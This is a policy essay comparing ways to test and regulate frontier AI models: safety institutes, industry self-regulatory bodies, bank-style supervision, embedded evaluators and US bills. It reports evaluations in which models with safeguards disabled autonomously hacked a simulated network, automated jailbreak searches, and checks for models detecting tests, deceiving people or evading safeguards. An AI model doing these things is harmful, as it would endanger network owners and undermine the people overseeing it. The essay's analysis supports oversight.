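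While preparing the GPT-5.6 family of models, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on one kind of test, an automated search for jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, or 7% of CAISI's annual funding.

UK AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director used to be the top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. It works on a wider range of dangers than the June order covers, including whether models detect that they are being tested and whether chatbots can change people's political opinions (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). Developers give it access to leading models before release, but this is voluntary because it has no regulatory powers either.

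UK AISI publishes much of what it finds, but CAISI may be less free to do so. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to White House officials to ask about reports that they had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. CAISI cannot block a model, so if it also cannot warn the public about one, it can influence only the officials who read its reports.

### What a successful hack proves

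On 1 December UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had deliberately made the network difficult to attack and had not planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released five months earlier, never took over the network. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the company's highest level of hacking risk.

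This is strong evidence about what the models can do, because a few successes are enough to show that an attack is possible, whereas a drug trial needs thousands of patients to rule out a rare harm. An attacker also would not need a government's budget, since $100,000 would pay for about 595 attempts on networks like this one at $168 each.

The test is much weaker evidence about what will happen. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, so the test does not show how often an ordinary customer could get this kind of help. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice the intruder and cut it off. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. No test of a model can show how many people will try to use it this way, or whether hospitals will have fixed their systems by then.

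A model's failure in a test is harder to interpret than a success. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. Five attempts would reveal the ability only 23% of the time, while 100 attempts would reveal it more than 99% of the time. An attacker needs only one success and can keep paying for attempts. UK AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can make models look less dangerous than they are (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A regulator should therefore ask how much the testers spent before treating a model's failure as reassuring.

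The institute published the result about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the institute had no veto, it could describe the danger without having to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough to put such a model on sale, and it left that decision to the company.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The FDA both judges the evidence and decides whether to approve a product, and Carpenter and Ezell think this is why it gets good evidence. Another, practical argument for combining the jobs is that the people who understand the tests should make the decision. The export-control bureau had to judge a jailbreak without doing the analysis itself. A body with CAISI's expertise and the bureau's powers might have asked for a better filter before it wrote the letter.

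The main argument for separating testing from judging the results is that a body that judges its own tests has nobody to catch its mistakes. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models before the agencies make the final decision. This would take longer, but the centres have the secure buildings and the staff, and they don't depend on money from AI companies.

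The NSA also has its own interest in these models. Part of its job is to break into foreign computers, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a model the NSA has studied in secret and then allowed onto the market has not passed a safety review, because the public has learned nothing and one country's intelligence services have had early access to a powerful tool. That seems right about safety in general, but an agency that knows how attackers work is still a good choice to run the hacking tests.

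Separation may also make developers franker, because the testing body can't punish them. UK AISI might see less if awkward results could delay a launch. UK AISI can also replace a test as soon as models outgrow it, while the FDA had to defend its changing demands for vaping studies in court. In the United States, a body that only tests might be able to keep leaders whom the president can't fire at will.

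Voluntary access is fragile because a developer that disliked a harsh report could withhold its next model, and testers know this when they write their reports. How much this matters depends on whether companies would keep cooperating with an institute that embarrassed them. So far the leading ones mostly have, and they have had a strong reason to, since both the British and American governments could pass stricter laws.

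Legislators could give a testing body the legal right to examine models and publish its findings, but leave the decision about release to someone else. American aviation works roughly this way after a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and publishes its conclusions, but only the FAA can ground the aircraft. Because the board's conclusions are public, everyone can see if the FAA ignores its advice.

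## An industry-funded body or bank-style supervision

AI companies have most of the money and engineers that a testing body needs. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry fund such a body under government oversight. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Another model is bank supervision, in which government examiners oversee the whole company and watch for trouble that could spread to others.

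### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the brokerage industry to write and enforce the industry's own rules under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and they pay fees based on their revenue, trading and number of brokers. Most of FINRA's rules need SEC approval. The SEC can also rewrite or delete rules already in force, as Thomas explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

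FINRA's staff examine member firms regularly, and riskier firms more often. Most firms accused of a violation settle. In November 2026 one firm agreed to pay $4.2 million for failings that included opening more than 120,000 accounts without properly checking customers' identities. More than 50 customers had sent a photo of a landscape instead of an ID, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026). A firm that contests a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA can also expel a firm, which usually puts it out of business, but a federal appeals court held in 2024 that it probably can't do so before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

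Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rules (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). An AI body could have the same problem. If a developer could save $50 million by skipping some tests, and the body would catch it one time in four, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make skipping them unprofitable.

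FINRA's predecessor, NASD, had a more serious failure. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which cost each investor a little on every share. Outsiders found this harm, which was spread across many investors, because they had trading data. Researchers would need similar access to records of AI use to find harms of this kind.

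In 1996 the SEC concluded that NASD had supervised the market poorly and that dealers had too much influence over NASD, and it required more public representation in NASD's governance. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. Even if that is right, the request is a good reason for Congress to write a public majority into any AI law, so that the AI body couldn't remove it with only a regulator's permission.

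### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis calls for a Frontier AI Standards Body with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model.

At first, companies would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. It would also check whether AI agents try to deceive people or get around their safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

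Hassabis wants the body to update the tests it uses about every three months and eventually write its own, which developers would not see in advance. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough, which no product-safety agency does. Competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law, so Congress would probably have to give them an exemption.

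The rules would also cover open-weight and foreign models. But a foreign developer that publishes its weights online has little reason to submit them for review, and American users could still download the model.

Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but said it had to come with a precise plan for making it mandatory.

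### From the Treasury plan to a private body

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The White House was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, partly because companies had complained about the administration's improvised restrictions on new models. The reporters, Eastland and Cook, wrote that it was unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. Hassabis proposed the 30-day review and the list of tests.

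By September the companies were going ahead without the government. OpenAI said it was working with its rivals on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They reportedly planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

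Without a supervisor, the industry-funded body would be closer to a trade association than to FINRA. Nobody could force a company to join, and no public official could reject a weak rule. Bessent himself told a House committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture," according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

The "morally binding" White House agreement of 29 September is also voluntary. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Each company is supposed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the results. But the agreement doesn't name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The heads of Microsoft and other large technology companies attended the meeting but didn't sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple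 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

A supervised body with binding rules would need a law. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed such a body among the ideas people had suggested. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency that also dealt with competition and data protection.

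### Five problems with the design

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen (the NSA's former chief AI officer), Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy say a FINRA-style body could work, but they raise five problems with the idea.

They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. The government's inquiry found that agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006. Giving public members a majority on the board would help protect an AI body's independence, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that they can develop conflicts of interest too.

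FINRA has never really had to deal with national security, but an office with early access to every leading AI model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. It could become an arm of the intelligence agencies, without the usual legal protections, if it worked too closely with them, but it might not examine the most dangerous abilities if it kept too far away.

An industry-funded body could also lack legitimacy. Foreign governments may not accept its standards if American companies pay for it. The American public may not trust it if it ignores jobs, privacy and inequality, none of which is on Hassabis's list of tests. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants the body to deal with population-level risk.

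The body would need guaranteed access to the models as well as people who know how to test them. Companies now usually grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than a federal agency normally pays. Even with enough engineers, the body would have no settled science of measurement, and a certificate could be out of date after a model's next update.

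Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate three jobs and their funding. People paid entirely with non-industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons. Evaluation would be separate from both. This is better than a single industry fund, because a company has less influence when it buys computers for the testers than when it helps decide what counts as a pass. It could still put pressure on the testers by threatening to stop paying for the computers.

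### Could an industry body be tougher than a government agency?

Thomas makes the best case for the model, arguing that Congress could let a government regulator pay engineers $1 million and write rules quickly, but in practice has given those freedoms to self-regulatory organisations in finance, electricity and horse racing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also defends the idea on the grounds that AI moves faster than federal rulemaking, although the Examiner had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier.

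Under Thomas's version, every developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to belong, and models would need to pass safety tests even if the company used them only internally. Independent governors would hold a majority of the board. New independent governors would need support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. If the board failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could write its own, so the board would gain nothing by delaying. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that a company's membership could depend on only one or two of its models.

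A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest suppliers and also develop AI models, so companies with an interest in the results of the body's reviews would still provide much of the money.

Thomas also argues that the president couldn't fire the board, even though the president can fire the head of a federal agency after *Trump v. Slaughter*. This is an advantage, but the courts limit how much power Congress can give a private body without government control. The supervising agency would have to approve the board's rules, and the president could fire the people who run that agency. The Cato Institute describes how authority over stockbrokers has gradually moved from FINRA to the SEC, so an AI body might also lose its independence.

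The nuclear industry's experience is more encouraging. After Three Mile Island, plant owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from one company to inspect another's reactors. A member of its advisory board writes in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that the institute made plants safer and more profitable. Owners had a strong reason to cooperate because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

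The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the commission shut it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board hard, and senior managers left. Peer review probably works better when a government agency can close the plant.

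Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, takes a similar view of AI in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026). He thinks an industry body could supplement public regulation but never replace it, and he warns against a system that favours a few established companies and their investors.

Wall Street's experience supports him. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme to supervise the largest investment banks. By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to emergency takeovers, and the other two members had put themselves under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and said it was clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

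### Supervising a whole company

Bank examiners judge the company itself, including its finances, managers and controls. At the largest banks, they work on site full-time. They have a legal right to see internal records, and their agency can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice before anyone has lost money. The agency doesn't need to identify a defective product or an injured customer.

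At an AI company, the same approach could cover much that a review before sale would miss. Examiners could look at prototypes, protection against theft, employees' warnings and the use of AI to build the next model. They could also notice that a company was cutting its safety staff as its models grew more capable, even if every model had passed its tests.

Since 2009, American regulators have also run stress tests on large banks. They imagine a severe recession, estimate each bank's losses and check whether enough capital would remain. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of capital and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, and would lose $70 billion in the scenario. The remaining $30 billion would be 3% of its risk-weighted assets. If the minimum were 4.5%, the bank would be $15 billion short. The 2009 test covered 19 companies and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total.

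Regulators test banks together because trouble at one can spread to others. If a bank sells bonds to protect itself, the price of those bonds may fall and cause losses at other banks that own them. Each firm can therefore manage its own risks well and still miss a danger to the whole system, as INSEAD Knowledge notes in drawing lessons from finance for technology companies.

AI services could fail in a similar way. In a simplified example, three companies each handle a third of all requests, and each has room for 20% more. If one shuts down, the other two can absorb only 40% of its requests, and the other 60% go unanswered. If the extra load crashes the two remaining systems, everyone loses service. A regulator checking each company separately would see a comfortable margin at all three. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June shows that a shutdown is a realistic scenario to test.

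Bank-style supervision would still miss harm that doesn't appear in a company's records, such as lost friendships. Bank supervisors also have the advantage that a bank's owners want many of the same precautions as the public, since foolish risks may destroy the bank. An AI company could remain very profitable while its product harmed other people, so examiners would need explicit authority to protect them.

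### How it failed before 2008

A public agency can also come to depend on the companies it regulates. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $307 billion in assets, collapsed in September 2008 after making many risky home loans. A Senate investigation found that federal examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there over five years, but their agency had not forced the bank to fix them. The agency was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of its income.

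Regulators also missed risks that crossed the boundaries between them. State officials supervised AIG's insurance companies, while another part of the group sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. When those securities fell in value, AIG couldn't meet its obligations. The government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it, largely to stop the losses from spreading. A regulator that examined only an AI developer's chatbot division could similarly miss risks in its research laboratory.

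Congress responded in 2010 with annual stress tests for the largest banks and a council of regulators to watch for risks across the system. It weakened some of the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, and Steele, in an interview on The FinReg Pod, connects this to the bank failures of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and its depositors then withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's stress tests in that period had assumed that rates would fall. An AI regulator would similarly need to change its test scenarios often and set a date by which a company must fix a problem or stop the activity.

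### Jayapal's charter

Under a framework Rep. Pramila Jayapal released on 1 October 2026, AI companies would need a federal charter to exist. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve charters for smaller companies. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the proposal as a framework and not yet a bill.

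Companies would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Each board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

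The framework would also separate AI developers from companies that own AI infrastructure, and bar the developers from search and social media. It doesn't define an "AI company" or explain how the separation would work, so it is unclear whether the rules would apply to whole corporate groups. If they did, Google and Meta would have to break up.

The charter covers more kinds of harm than Hassabis's body would, including harm to workers and competition. Its weakest part is the vote in Congress. In the early 19th century, state legislatures often approved banks one at a time, which encouraged bribery and favouritism. New York replaced this system in 1838 with general rules that any qualified group could meet, and today a federal office grants national bank charters using general criteria. Letting Jayapal's new authority decide for large companies as well would avoid repeating the state legislatures'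 mistake.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing AI has to bank examiners is a private arrangement. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

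OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which studies deception by AI models), Transluce (which builds tools for examining models) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings).

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Law | Company's permission | Agreement with a set scope |
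| Publication | Findings mostly confidential | Company has no veto | Company can request a delay |
| What the company can withhold | Very little | Narrow redactions from reports | Confidential information from reports |
| Power to order changes | Their agency has it | None | None |

With this access, METR estimated in an assessment published on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research, and said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

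This finding concerns how fast the company is developing new models, so testing a single model could not have produced it. It matters for safety because a regulator may have less time than it expects before the next model arrives.

On 10 November Anthropic said it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. METR's report may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

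Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redaction is hard to call narrow, and readers can't check METR's main conclusion for themselves. Congress could require developers to give the unredacted report to a government office with a legal duty to protect it, so someone with no stake in the company could judge both the evidence and the redactions.

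## Bills in Congress and state laws: which agency would review what

The FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers and their auditors to show the Commerce Department an unredacted report whenever it asked. Other bills would put the NSA, the Homeland Security Department or the Energy Department in charge of AI review.

None of these bills is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump can still veto what they pass. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. The White House's plan for AI legislation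 opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules, as Lennett reported in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026).

### Four bills side by side

The table compares four bills. The FRONTIER column follows the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The columns for Gottheimer's American AI Security Act and Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act follow descriptions in MeriTalk and Broadband Breakfast, respectively. The last column covers the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025.

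| | FRONTIER Act (July) | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce, with licensed private auditors | NSA, under Commerce rules | Homeland Security | Energy |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Powerful general-purpose models | Over $100 million to train, and $500 million earned in the previous year | Over 10^26 training operations |
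| Trigger | Release, major change, and a regular audit of the largest developers | First release or major change | Incident outside testing | Deployment |
| Evidence | Developer's risk assessment, auditor's report | NSA tests for cyber and weapons abilities | Incident report | Whatever the department requests, including code and weights |
| Deadline | Auditor reports at least every 6 months | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Developer reports within 15 days | Testing programme starts within 90 days of enactment |
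| If the reviewer is late | Release goes ahead, since it needs no approval | Developer may release | No review to wait for | Developer may release if it has cooperated |
| Powers after release | Emergency suspension, up to $10 million a day for defiance | New review after a major change | Slowdown or shutdown, up to $20 million a day for defiance | At least $1 million a day for violations |

Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but only if the agency finished its review on time. A company expecting unfavorable recommendations would therefore have a reason to submit its most complicated model when the reviewers were busiest.

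The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to join the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over what the department asked for before deploying a model, but the model wouldn't have to pass the tests.

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to drug approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that a company would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that voluntary rules are hard to sustain because companies that slow down for safety risk falling behind. That explains why the rules should bind every company, but it doesn't provide the tests an approval system would need.

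The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Hashim and colleagues say it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch the kinds of tests that have gone wrong. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so the owner of a hacked website would have a clearer claim. The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these provisions would take 18 months to start, while OpenAI took about five months to go from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra.

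In October, Sen. Maria Cantwell released a framework that relies on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI. NIST would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release, MeriTalk reports. NIST is good at writing standards that engineers accept but has little experience enforcing them, so another office would probably have to stop a company that failed its audit. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it in January.

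### Auditors with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers in three tiers. Anyone releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish its risk assessments by the release date and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that had also spent $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outsider each year to check whether it had followed the plan.

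Once its spending reached $10 billion and its revenue $5 billion, the company would also need an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the government. This auditor would judge whether the safety plan was good enough, which is much harder than checking whether the company had followed it.

The auditor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a softer version first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor another seven to say whether it was adequate. No clause directly fines a company for rejecting the auditor's advice, although the under secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

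An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had warned the developer about the problem and been ignored. But injured people could almost never sue the auditor, because they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

Supporters think competition will keep the auditors honest. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, praised the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases and called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world results. But in a market with about five customers, competition could make auditors less honest, because developers would choose their auditors and an auditor that lost one client might lose a fifth of its business. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points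 out that with so few laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. If Congress prefers private auditors, the under secretary could assign them to developers and rotate them.

The bill's safety standard is also permissive. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk but sets no upper limit on that risk. A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion pandemic, because the expected loss would be $16 billion. The comparison includes benefits of every kind but only catastrophic harms.

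The bill would let the under secretary raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. That seems to be the wrong direction, because Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold.

### Emergency orders and the November revision

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, and could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed.

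This emergency procedure is much better than the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June. The secretary would have to give criteria for lifting the order and tell Congress within three days. The procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a future secretary might still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as access by foreign spies.

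Courts could not review the decision until there was a final order, except on constitutional claims. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and a model could again be offline for that long without a judge ever deciding whether the evidence was good enough.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency powers, but says limiting those powers makes some sense if you don't trust the executive branch. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes that assessment and accuses Anthropic of protecting itself at the expense of safety. Given what happened in June,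 Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the commerce secretary go through a judge, but the requirement is still a reasonable safeguard if the judge can act within hours.

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, without the full text. The revised bill would let stronger state laws remain in force. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

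### What the choice of agency changes

Testing whether a model can help someone build nuclear or biological weapons sometimes requires classified information, because the testers have to know whether its answers are right. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviewers. The NSA and the Energy Department have the clearances, but they couldn't publish much of what they found.

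In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that a review isn't meaningful oversight if intelligence officials conduct it, the industry helps design it, and there are no consequences when a model is found dangerous. Gottheimer's bill would address part of this objection by giving the NSA's recommendations legal force, but it wouldn't cover dangers outside the NSA's field.

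The Department of Homeland Security includes the government's cybersecurity agency, for which Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion. The agency already works with hospitals and water systems, so it could warn likely victims if an AI agent escaped. That is a good reason to send it incident reports, but protecting hospitals and water systems is different from finding out what an unreleased model can do.

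Commerce already has testers at CAISI. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have authorised $100 million a year for the office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is nearly seven times IFP's estimate of CAISI's 2026 funding. Without that money, requiring government testing could lead to long delays or superficial reviews.

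Commerce also promotes American industry, which complicates its role as a reviewer. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then. Such decisions require the department to weigh sales against security.

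The July text would increase this conflict. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary for AI security, apparently without Senate confirmation, and could issue an emergency order over that official's objection. Congress could at least require the under secretary to publish a separate technical opinion.

A new independent agency would not have Commerce's trade duties, but it would take time to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, partly with staff from existing regulators. The Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013. If Congress created an AI agency in early 2027 and the process took as long, the agency wouldn't have a confirmed head until 2030. It would also compete for staff with the companies it regulated, and Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into industry.

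### Which bills reach population-level harm?

The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The risk of a chatbot contributing to 10,000 separate suicides would not meet this definition. Gottheimer's bill focuses on cyber threats and weapons, and Lieu's focuses on shutting systems down.

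The Center for Democracy & Technology warns in a paper that industry proposals for outside audits mostly target catastrophes and may miss civil rights harms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The same criticism applies to most of the frontier bills.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill goes further, but it would have the Energy Department review effects on civil liberties and labour markets, and the department's laboratories have few people who study hiring. Cantwell's framework fits these harms better because it would require human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and let people challenge decisions influenced by AI. Jayapal's charter proposal would also cover these harms.

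A bill from Reps. Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs would have the FTC set disclosure rules for general-purpose models. Developers would describe their training data and the precautions they take with questions about elections, hiring and medicine, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Researchers could use this information to look for patterns of harm, but the bill doesn't require anyone to do so. It also exempts fully open-source models.

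Other bills address environmental harm. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes one that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects to the EPA every year. A centre drawing 50 megawatts all year would use 0.44 terawatt-hours, about 0.25% of what all American data centres used in 2023. The bill wouldn't limit energy or water use.

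The House passed another bill in September by 417 votes to 3. It would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it, although 57 senators voted in favour. Even so, legislators agree much more about electricity costs than about AI models, probably because voters can see those costs.

None of the frontier bills copies the tobacco law's requirement to weigh the effects on users and non-users together.

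### One model under three bills

A hypothetical company has $20 billion in revenue and has spent $30 billion on AI over three years. It trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, spends $300 million on the computing, and releases the model in January. It updates the model every month, earns $2 billion from it in the first year, and publishes the weights the following February.

Under the July FRONTIER text, the company could launch in January without permission, as long as it published its risk assessment. The licensed auditor would report on the company at least twice a year. The monthly updates are harder to classify because the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the company deploys the model, such as adding a feature. An update that only made the model better at hacking might not count. The auditor would still have to file a new report within seven days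 of deciding that new abilities had made an earlier finding invalid.

The bill lists publishing the weights as an example of a substantial modification, so the company would have to publish another assessment, but it could do so on the same day it released the weights. If officials then found a serious danger, an emergency order would bind the company and anyone knowingly working with it, but not others who had already downloaded a copy.

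Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would examine the model before the January launch. If every update counted as a substantial modification and every review took the full 60 days, the agency would always have two reviews of this model under way, and each update would reach customers two months late. If officials narrowed the definition of a substantial modification to avoid this, small updates could add up to a large change without a review.

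It's unclear whether publishing the same weights that customers already use through the company's servers would count as a modification, and the Commerce Department should say explicitly that it does. Release after a missed deadline would also be much riskier if the weights are published, because the NSA couldn't correct its mistake by asking the company to withdraw the model.

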